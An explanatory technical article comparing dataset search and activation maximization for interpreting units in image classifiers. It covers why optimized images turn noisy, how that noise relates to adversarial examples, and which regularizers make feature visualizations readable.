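# Optimized images and real dataset examples as ways to see what a neural network unit responds to

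## What are the two ways of finding out what a unit responds to?

Dataset search and activation maximization are two methods for finding out what a unit in a neural network responds to. A unit is any single quantity that the network computes from its input. In dataset search, or retrieval, a researcher runs a large collection of real inputs through the network and looks at the ones that produce the highest values of that quantity, which are the unit's natural exemplars. In activation maximization, the researcher builds an input by changing it step by step to increase the quantity. The result is an optimized image, also known as a feature visualization. Researchers developed both methods mainly on networks that classify photographs, and most of the evidence about the methods comes from those networks.

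### The network and its units

Researchers usually study a convolutional image classifier. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. The network takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs with 1.3 million training images. It has eight layers. The first layer slides 96 filters, each a grid of weights 7 pixels wide, across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighborhood, leaving 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. The second layer's filters slide over these maps in the same way. The first five layers are of this kind. In the next two, every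 number depends on all the numbers in the previous layer, and the last layer scores the categories.

Each number in a map is the output of one neuron, and for a given image that output is the neuron's activation. The neurons in a map share a filter and differ only in the part of the image they cover. Together they form a channel.

Training adjusts the weights so that the correct category receives a higher probability, but nobody specifies what a channel in the middle should detect. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found that channel 151 in the fifth layer of a similar network responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no face category. Their explanation is that a face is useful partial information for some later decision. Seeing what units respond to can also help improve a network. When Zeiler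 and Fergus inspected the first two layers of an earlier classifier, they found filters that neglected the middle range of detail, as well as patterns caused by sampling the image too coarsely. They made the filters smaller and halved the step, and the classifier improved.

### Searching a dataset

Retrieval computes the unit's activation f(x) for every input x in a finite dataset D, sorts the inputs by activation and keeps the top k.

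Before ranking photographs, the researcher has only to decide how to reduce each one's activations to a single number. Channel 151, for example, has a 13 by 13 map, so each photograph produces 169 activations. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of averaging over positions. Zeiler and Fergus instead ranked the strongest individual activations and cut out the patch of image behind each. For channel 151, Yosinski and colleagues display the top nine patches from the training set, and all nine show human faces. Averaging this channel's activations will tend to favor a photograph of a crowd, whereas taking the maximum can pick out one clear face in a corner.

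The search takes one forward pass through the network per image, or 1.3 million passes for the ImageNet training set. Each pass also computes every other unit, so a researcher who stores the values can look up the next channel with almost no extra computation. The output is a handful of real images, commonly nine, with their scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that units in early layers often fire in only a few patches, or a single one, and that showing the full photograph is then not very informative. The sorted list also includes images below the top k, so the same search finds inputs that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all.

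### Building an input

Activation maximization starts from an image of random noise and repeats one update:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here ∂f/∂x is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel value increases, and η is a small step size. The gradient is computed by backpropagation, and the network's weights stay fixed. Training also uses backpropagation, but to change the weights instead of the image.

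For channel 151, the input image is 227 by 227 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers, all random at the start. A forward pass gives the channel's 169 activations, and f(x) is their average. A backward pass gives the slope of f(x) with respect to each input number. The researcher adds η times each slope to the corresponding number, then repeats the process with the new image for a set number of steps or until the activation is high enough.

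The input needs some limit, because otherwise the activation can grow without end. Before the step that removes negative values, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum plus a constant, f(x) = w·x + b. The gradient is w for every input, so each step adds another ηw, and the activation keeps growing while the image only gains contrast. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, therefore held the length of the input, ‖x‖, at a fixed value ρ. The best input is then ρw/‖w‖, which is the filter itself drawn as a picture. Deeper units have no such formula, and the ascent may end on a local peak that isn't the highest. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. But they were using tiny images, handwritten digits and 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs.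 With 20-pixel patches, the results from different starts no longer agreed.

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2560 steps per image, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1000. For a single unit, that is far less computation than a pass over ImageNet. But the optimization must be repeated for every unit, and GoogLeNet, the classifier studied in *Feature Visualization*, has more than 5000 channels, according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features*. At 2560 steps each, that makes about 13 million forward passes and as many backward passes. On this arithmetic, retrieval requires less computation than optimization after a few hundred units.

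The two methods also require different kinds of access. Yosinski and colleagues call retrieval "dataset-centric", since it requires data as well as a trained network, and optimization "network-centric", since it requires only the network and can be done without the training images. Optimization does require computing gradients, whereas retrieval only requires reading activations. Optimization produces a synthetic image and the unit's activation for it. With the basic update rule alone, the image is mostly noise, and the readable pictures in the literature all come from adding constraints.

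### Choosing what to maximize

Both procedures work with any objective f, so the choice of f comes before the choice of method. The objective can be the activation of one neuron, which responds to one location in the image, or the average activation of a channel, which covers all locations. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. For vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, Zhu and Cangelosi treat one coordinate of the internal representation, combined over all patches, as the counterpart of a channel. One can look for the lowest value of f instead of the highest. Molnar shows a GoogLeNet unit whose activation is most positive for wheels and negative for something with eyes.

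For an output category, one can optimize an image to raise either the category's raw score (the logit) or the probability that the network derives from it. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the softmax function gives category i a probability of exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all categories. Suppose three categories each score 2, so that each has a probability of one third. Raising the first score to 4 lifts its probability to 0.79, but so does lowering the other two scores to 0. An image can therefore reach a high probability for "ladybug" by containing no evidence for other categories. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by optimizing the scores. They mention this effect as the standard explanation, but say the softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

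Maximizing the probability still has an advantage, because it favors whatever sets a class apart from the others. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image with a high score for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high score for "impala" too, because the animals look alike. Maximizing the probability of "hartebeest" favors the features that distinguish it. For the same reason, sorting photographs by score may give a different list from sorting them by probability.

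An objective can also combine many neurons. If a(x) is the list of a layer's activations on input x and v is a list of weights of the same length, then v·a(x) measures how far the layer's response points in the direction v. A single neuron is the special case where v has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies both methods to directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It divides v·a(x) by the length of a(x) so that an input cannot score highly just by activating the whole layer strongly. The optimized images exaggerate features of the intended concept and are consistent with the real examples.

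Directions matter because a neuron often has no single clear meaning. A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as the one Olah and colleagues show that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread them across shared neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature and often has a clearer meaning than a neuron. Researchers interpret these features with the same two methods.

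### Where the methods came from

Both ideas are older than the networks they are now applied to. Neuroscientists have long described a sensory cell by its preferred stimulus, the one that makes it fire most. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that did not respond to their light and dark spots. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that they were sliding a glass slide into the projecting instrument when the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the slide's edge, which cast a thin moving shadow at a particular angle. This resembles searching a dataset for the example that most activates a unit, although the collection of stimuli was very small and the experimenters had not meant to include the one that worked.

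Optimization on living cells followed in the 1970s. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, trace it to Harth and Tzanakou, whose Alopex procedure found stimuli for cells in the frog visual system. Nobody can compute the gradient of a living cell's response, so the procedure made random changes to the stimulus, recorded which changes coincided with more firing, and adjusted the stimulus accordingly. DiMattina and Zhang also caution that one can learn little from a peak alone about how a cell responds to other stimuli.

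Erhan and colleagues brought optimization to deep networks in 2009. They first considered picking the real inputs with the highest activation, but objected that one would not know how many to keep, how to combine them, or which part of each input mattered. They then reasoned that searching only existing images was needlessly restrictive. Their networks learned from unlabeled data, unlike the classifiers described above. Le and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, used both methods on a neuron that had come to detect faces. They showed the 48 test images with the highest activation, with a single optimized image below them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied optimization to convolutional classifiers.

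In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus used real image patches instead of optimized images. They objected that optimization needed a careful starting point and gave no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the activation the same. Showing nine real patches that strongly activate a unit side by side gives some of this information, because a viewer can see what varies among them.

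### One scale, and a dispute about its ends

Olah and colleagues place the two methods at opposite ends of one scale. Both search for an input with a high f(x), but optimization allows any grid of pixel values, while the other method allows only images from the dataset. Intermediate methods penalize fine-grained noise, require an image to keep its effect after a small shift or rotation, or use models that have learned what real images look like. Moving toward the dataset end makes the results more realistic but also brings back the accidental correlations of real photographs.

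The scale leaves out one difference between the methods, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare both methods with the distribution of natural images. They describe retrieval as sampling from that distribution after removing every image below some activation cutoff. Optimization with a penalty finds a single peak, which can be quite unlike any sampled image because images have so many dimensions. They also criticize retrieval because very high activations are rare, so most of the retrieved images have activations just above the cutoff, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them.

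People disagree about which method gives the better account of a unit. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates the causes of an activation from things that only accompany them. If a channel's top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, to take Molnar's example, the viewer cannot tell whether the dog, the ball or the pair matters. Optimization would not add a ball that contributes nothing to the activation, because there would be no gradient toward it. The worry about photographs is justified. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 sparse autoencoder features for which two ways of writing descriptions had differed most in accuracy. In one of their two models, descriptions based on the top photographs, with the active regions highlighted, named an animal for 125 features that concerned the background. Blacking out the inactive regions reduced that to 19. Because they chose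 features on which the two kinds of description disagreed, the counts do not measure how common the error is, but the drop suggests that showing only the active regions can avoid much of it. This remedy has limits in transformers, which mix information across the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patch where a feature fires is often not the patch that made it fire.

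The case for real examples is that they show how the unit responds to actual images. An optimized image shows that a pattern can activate the unit when every pixel is free to change, but that pattern may never appear in a photograph. Olah and colleagues concede that unconstrained optimization finds ways of activating neurons that do not occur in real life, and that a dataset offers more variety. Experiments with human viewers have not favored optimization so far. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that people predicted activations correctly 92% of the time after seeing real examples and 82% after seeing optimized ones. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images help people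 understand what causes a unit to activate, and found no significant advantage over other kinds of picture.

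## Why does plain optimization produce noise instead of a picture?

Without constraints on the image, activation maximization usually produces a picture that activates the unit strongly but in which a person can't recognize anything. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet image classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, unnaturally colored noise.

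Researchers describe such noise by its frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it alternates between light and dark across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. At the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, light and dark alternate from each pixel to the next. A high-frequency artifact is a fine pattern that raises an activation but contains nothing recognizable. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not remove these patterns. Some of what the unit detects tends to appear after long optimization, but the noise still dominates the image.

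### Static classified with near certainty

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a classifier can be very confident about such images. They started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, then changed the image until AlexNet gave one class a probability of 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable.

They also ran an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. It makes random changes to pixel values and keeps an image whenever it beats the best score so far for some class. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that the network labeled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The search did worse on ImageNet, where the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, though it found images that scored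 at least 99% for 45 of the 1000 classes. A second version of the search, which could draw only regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes, reached a median of 88.11%.

Random changes also found high-scoring static, so the noise can't be purely a by-product of following gradients. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it comes from the way classifiers learn. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and nothing in its training confines the region labeled "lion" to images close to those of real lions. Most of that region may consist of images unlike any photograph. This would explain why a high-scoring image need not be recognizable, but not why gradient ascent so often produces fine-grained patterns.

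### How downsampling leaves a checkerboard in the gradient

*Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to two kinds of layers that shrink the image, strided convolutions and pooling, but notes that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. A strided convolution moves its filter by more than one pixel at a time, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this makes the gradient uneven.

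Suppose a filter with three weights moves along a row of nine pixels, x₁ to x₉, two pixels at a time. The first output is y₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The second covers x₃ to x₅, the third x₅ to x₇ and the fourth x₇ to x₉. The objective f is the sum of the four outputs, so the gradient at each output is 1. Backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the three weights and adds the results to the gradients of the three pixels under that output. Pixels x₃, x₅ and x₇ each receive two contributions because two windows overlap there.

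| Pixel | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs it feeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ + w₃ | w₂ | w₁ + w₃ | w₂ | w₁ + w₃ | w₂ | w₃ |

If every weight is 1, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 away from the ends. Starting from uniform gray, ten steps of size 0.1 brighten x₃, x₅ and x₇ by 2 and the pixels between them by 1. This produces stripes at the highest frequency the grid can represent. In two dimensions, a pixel's row and column counts multiply, so it feeds four, two or one outputs, and the stripes become a checkerboard.

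Wider filters make the counts more even. In the Zeiler and Fergus network, whose first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, a pixel away from the border feeds between 9 and 16 positions in each map. But equal counts do not guarantee an even gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a filter 2 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time, so that every pixel feeds exactly one output. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, and the gradient repeats that pattern across the image. The gradient can also be even when the counts are not, if the weights compensate. In the table, the interior gradient would be flat if w₂ equaled w₁ + w₃, but ordinary training does not favor that equality. An extreme case of uneven counts is a filter 1 pixel wide that moves 2 pixels at a time, as in the widely used classifier ResNet-50. *Model Stitching and Visualization How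 GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through such a layer.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood, distributes the gradient unevenly in another way. On the backward pass, the position that held the largest value receives the whole gradient and its neighbors receive none. If a layer pools the values 3, 7, 2 and 5 in pairs, only the 7 and the 5 receive any gradient, whereas average pooling would split it equally within each pair. Because the largest value can be anywhere in its neighborhood, max pooling leaves a less regular pattern than a checkerboard.

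*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in a ResNet-50 by computing, layer by layer, how much of the gradient's strength lay at each frequency. High frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step between the network's blocks. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the effect doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Networks with average pooling had clearly less high-frequency content. The paper measured gradients, not finished optimized images, but activation maximization adds up hundreds or thousands of gradients, and a pattern that falls on the same pixels at every step will accumulate. Odena and colleagues show that moving the image to a different position before each step weakens the artifacts, as expected if they are tied to the pixel grid.

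The checkerboard accurately reflects differences in how strongly pixels affect f. In the example with equal weights, x₃ influences f through two outputs, so brightening it raises f twice as much as brightening x₄. The pattern is an artifact in the sense that these differences come from the arrangement of the layers and not from anything in photographs.

### The spectrum of optimized images

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues optimized ten images for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes to raise a vision transformer's score for that class. They averaged the strength of each frequency over the finished images and compared it with the same average over the ImageNet training photographs. The optimized images had much more energy at high frequencies.

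The excess appeared even though they used a Fourier parameterization instead of plain optimization. This method describes the image as a sum of waves and amplifies the low frequencies, which is meant to prevent the excess. They did not see it in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks, and suggest that amplifying the low frequencies may stop working when a network is very deep.

The comparison shows that downsampling cannot be the whole explanation. A standard vision transformer has no max pooling, and it cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, so the uneven counts in the table do not arise. Muzellec and colleagues also found high-frequency gradients in VGG, which uses max pooling, but its optimized images showed no high-frequency excess once they used the Fourier parameterization. Zhu and Cangelosi still list the noise among the central challenges of feature visualization.

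### The same gradient as an adversarial attack

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network's output changes greatly. The usual way to make one is almost the same as activation maximization. The attacker starts from a photograph x₀ instead of random noise and follows the gradient toward a different class. After each step, the attacker pulls the image back if it is more than a small distance ε from x₀. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions a photograph of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after such a change. Optimization from noise has no original image to stay close to, so the change can be as large as the pixel range allows.

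Noisy optimized images and adversarial examples also look alike in their fine structure. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that adversarial examples differ from natural images mainly at high frequencies. When the experimenters mixed frequency bands from natural and adversarial images, the adversarial version's middle and high frequencies caused most of the drop in ordinary networks' performance. An explanation of adversarial examples should therefore help explain noisy optimized images. It may not carry over completely, because attacks usually target a class score and make tiny changes, whereas feature visualization often targets a channel in the middle of a network and can change the image completely.

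### Is the noise an artifact or a feature?

The noise may come from blind spots that have nothing to do with how the network handles photographs, in which case a researcher loses nothing by suppressing it. Alternatively, the network may use these fine patterns to classify real photographs, even though people cannot see them. Suppressing the noise would then hide part of what the unit responds to.

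*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues for the second reading. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. The paper calls a quantity f(x) computed from the image x a useful feature if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst small change to each image, and non-robust if the adversary can remove or reverse the correlation. A small change to the pixels can erase a faint texture but not an ear, so the texture could be non-robust.

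To test whether networks use such features, they took each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class at random. They altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabeled. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new class depended on the original one, so that everything a person could see in the training images pointed to a wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore contain information that helps classify real photographs.

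Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that feature visualization methods that force an explanation to look natural hide predictive features that the network uses. But their experiment shows only that some adversarial changes use real features. They acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite some that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network cannot learn to classify photographs.

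Later work disputes how much of the effect non-robust features explain. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and that it cannot. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) take a middle position, proposing that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

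Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds of adversarial example and measured their proportions. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how far each adversarial change moved the copies' average output. They scaled this score so that 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, and 0 means the change affects only the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 3/255 of its range, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8/255. Small changes therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while larger changes mostly exploit features that the copies share.

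Since activation maximization changes an image much more than that, this result favors the view that its noise contains features the network uses. The shared architecture of the copies could also explain the result, because they would share any sensitivity that comes from the arrangement of the layers. But in a test with a limit of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept their effect 95% of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes. A pattern that depended on exact pixel positions should have lost its effect much more often.

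Superposition offers another explanation, in which the features are real but mostly unrelated to the unit. Suppose a layer represents each feature i by a direction vᵢ of length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. If there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading out feature j then gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

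When features share neurons, which is called superposition, other active features interfere with the reading for feature j. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that this interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural data. If twenty unrelated features each have an activation of 1 and overlap with feature j by 0.1, they add 2 to its reading even when feature j is absent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that an attacker's changes look like noise because they contain traces of many features that have only shared neurons in common with the target. In experiments on toy models and the image classifier ResNet-18, superposition appeared to be at least one cause of adversarial examples.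 If noisy optimized images arise in the same way, a researcher could learn little from much of the noise about what the unit detects in photographs, even though every trace in it came from a real feature.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

Some networks give recognizable images without any constraint. In adversarial training, the weights are adjusted to minimize the loss on the worst small change to each training image instead of the loss on the image itself:

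minimize over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss and δ is the change to the image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 this way and another normally. They then optimized images to maximize individual neurons in the last layer before the class scores, starting from photographs or noise and using no regularizer. For the normal network, images with high activations were easy to find, but they looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the images contained recognizable patterns, and maximizing a given neuron produced the same concept from different starting images. The test photographs that most activated the neuron also contained that concept.

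Both networks had the same architecture, so strides and pooling alone do not make noise inevitable. As in the small example, weights can compensate for an uneven layout, and adversarial training pushes the network toward such weights because it penalizes sensitivity to small changes of any kind. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) describes the same effect without adversarial training, in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the image. With little added noise, optimization produced scattered features of the target class, and with more noise it tended to produce a single coherent object.

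These experiments show that the noise comes from a sensitivity to small changes that ordinary training doesn't remove. They cannot show whether that sensitivity reflects blind spots or useful features, because robust training reduces both. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected against changes that affect only one network. They also found that an attacker needed a much larger change, around 32/255, to exploit shared features on CIFAR-10.

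Images that look natural do not necessarily match real photographs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized class scores in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and obtained realistic images of ImageNet classes. They started from random images with the average colors and layout of each class, which probably helped. The resulting images beat those from BigGAN, a dedicated image generator, by 259 to 233 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers attribute the high Inception Score to the images still being essentially adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of the network that computes the score.

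A robust network is also a different network from the one a researcher may want to understand. The one Santurkar and colleagues used for ImageNet was only 45% accurate, and its units may not correspond to those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

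## Which hand-made constraints make optimized images readable?

With an ordinary network, a researcher gets readable pictures by limiting the images that the search can reach, or by making some images easier to reach than others. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

maximize f(x) − λR(x).

The regularizer, R(x), is a number that should be small for images that resemble photographs and large for all others. The constant λ sets how heavily R(x) counts against the activation, and λ = 0 gives optimization without a regularizer. No known R captures the whole structure of natural images, so, as Fel and colleagues note, researchers use stand-ins, such as the size of the pixel values or the differences between neighboring pixels. Other constraints change the image at random before it enters the network, or change the coordinates in which the image is optimized.

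These constraints are hand-made in the sense that a person chose them from general knowledge about images, using at most a simple average from a dataset. Zhou and colleagues warn that such manual design may introduce outside biases. Each constraint leaves marks on the picture, and a viewer who doesn't recognize them may attribute them to the unit.

### Keeping pixel values small

The simplest regularizer is R(x) = ‖x‖², the sum of all squared pixel values, with zero standing for mid-gray. Like the fixed length that Erhan and colleagues imposed, it keeps the activation from growing without end. For a first-layer neuron with filter w, the gradient of the objective is w − 2λx, which reaches zero at x = w/(2λ), so the result is again the filter, with a contrast that depends on λ. For a deeper unit, the penalty moves every pixel a fixed fraction of the way back to gray at each step, so a pixel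 keeps its color only if that color continues to raise the activation.

Scrambling the pixels of a photograph leaves ‖x‖² unchanged, so the penalty λ‖x‖² cannot favor the photograph over the scrambled version. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared the regularizers then in use on a version of AlexNet. They report that penalties on pixel size suppress extreme colors but do not make the overall mix of colors realistic. The contrast of the finished image depends largely on λ, the weight of the penalty. A gray area shows only that the pixels there affected the unit's activation too little to outweigh the penalty.

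### Penalizing differences between neighbors

Total variation adds up the differences between adjacent pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|, summed over all positions i, j.

Three rows of six pixels show how it works. The last column gives the result of squaring the differences instead.

| Row | Pixels | Total variation | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
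| Gradual shading | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stripes | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |

Total variation penalizes the stripes five times as much as the edge, which is why it removes noise. It penalizes the sharp edge and the gradual shading equally, so it doesn't favor softening an edge, whereas a penalty on squared differences would favor the gradual shading.

Nguyen and colleagues credit total variation with preserving edges, while *Feature Visualization* groups it with the methods that discourage real edges along with noise. The table shows how both can be right. An edge adds to the penalty in proportion to its height and length, so a faint edge may disappear while a strong one stays sharp. The penalty suppresses fine texture such as fur the most, because it has many small differences. Images optimized with this penalty therefore typically have flat patches with crisp borders,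 and their lack of texture isn't evidence that the unit ignores texture.

Reducing total variation can be enough by itself to make optimized images readable. Nguyen and colleagues alternated between one step up the gradient and 100 iterations of a procedure that finds a nearby image with lower total variation. They judged by eye that the pictures were fairly good and that adding random shifts did not improve them.

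Both penalties are still used. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) subtracts them from the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature in the classifier ResNet-18, and also randomly shifts, scales and rotates the image. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise first, and the final image had the texture of a golf ball.

### Blurring the image as it develops

A researcher can also blur the image slightly after every step instead of subtracting a penalty. Blurring multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor g that is close to 1 for coarse waves and much smaller for fine ones. If the gradient adds an amount p to a wave's strength s before each blur, the strength settles where s = g(s + p), which gives s = pg/(1 − g). With the same p, a coarse wave with g = 0.99 settles at 99p, and a fine wave with g = 0.5 settles at p. *Feature Visualization* explains that blurring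 is equivalent to a squared penalty on each wave's strength, with a weight that depends on the wave's frequency.

Blurring weakens sharp edges along with the noise, because edges are made partly of fine waves. Nguyen and colleagues found that the images it produced were recognizable but too blurry. They got better results by starting with a wide blur and gradually narrowing it while shifting the image at random. This worked as well as total variation. Their explanation is that the wide blur helps the search find a good overall layout, and narrowing it leaves little blur in the final image.

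A bilateral filter preserves edges better than a blur does. It averages each pixel mainly with neighbors of similar color, so it smooths the areas on either side of a strong edge without mixing them. Weak contrasts still fade, and the picture can look painted. The constraint alone may produce the softness in a blurred image, or the smooth areas inside firm outlines in a bilaterally filtered one.

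### Shifting, scaling and rotating at random

Transformation robustness means that the image must activate the unit even after small changes. If τ is a random shift, scaling or rotation, the objective becomes the average activation over all such changes:

maximize E[f(τ(x))].

Researchers approximate the gradient of this average over many steps instead of computing the average exactly. At each step, they draw one random τ, apply it to the image, and follow the gradient for the transformed version.

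Random shifts counter the checkerboard patterns that strided layers leave in the gradient. In the nine-pixel example with equal weights, the gradient alternated between 2 and 1 because the filter moved two pixels at a time. If the image shifts by zero or one pixel with equal probability before each step, each interior pixel has a gradient of 2 half the time and 1 the other half. The gradient at each of these pixels then averages 1.5, so the stripes disappear.

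Blurring the gradient would have the same effect in this example, but random shifts preserve real edges better. Many units respond to an edge wherever it appears, so the gradient strengthens the same edge after every shift, and the edge stays sharp. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a more general constraint on high frequencies.

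Nguyen and colleagues applied shifting by optimizing random windows of 227 by 227 pixels on a canvas of 272 by 272. The images were crisp, but they still had unnatural colors and repeated fragments that did not fit together, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. The researchers explain that a single gradient step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and adds pieces of new ones.

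The remedy, center-biased regularization, is based on the observation that very strong smoothing tends to produce one blurry object in the middle. The procedure has five phases. In the first three, of 150 steps each, the smoothing gets weaker and the canvas grows from 227 to 327 pixels, while the windows stay close to its center. A fourth phase of 30 steps sharpens only the central region, and a final 10 steps sharpen the rest. For the "milk can" class, the result is usually one milk can instead of many pieces. The procedure puts the can in the middle and is also largely the reason there is only one.

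Random transformations can also hide a real preference. If a unit responds only to lines within one degree of vertical, an image optimized to activate it under random rotations of up to five degrees may show a fan of lines at several angles, so that one is always close to vertical, even though a single vertical line is enough to activate the unit.

### Changing the coordinates of the search

Some researchers reduce the high frequencies in the gradient instead of in the image. *Feature Visualization* points out that this isn't clearly regularization, because a high-frequency pattern can still build up if every gradient step adds to it. This is called preconditioning in optimization. It still maximizes the same f, but in different coordinates.

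In a Fourier parameterization, the coordinates describe waves. For each wave k, the search adjusts a number zₖ, and the image contains the wave with coefficient wₖzₖ, where wₖ is a fixed weight. Let gₖ be the slope of f with respect to the coefficient in the image. The slope with respect to zₖ is then wₖgₖ, so a step changes zₖ by ηwₖgₖ, and the coefficient in the image changes by

η wₖ² gₖ.

In photographs, a wave's strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency. If the weights follow the same rule, all the zₖ have about equal energy for a typical photograph, as *Feature Visualization* recommends. With these weights and the same slope, a wave with 100 cycles across the image grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. Adam, the optimizer used in practice, rescales the steps so that each zₖ changes by a similar amount, which reduces the difference to a factor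 of about 100.

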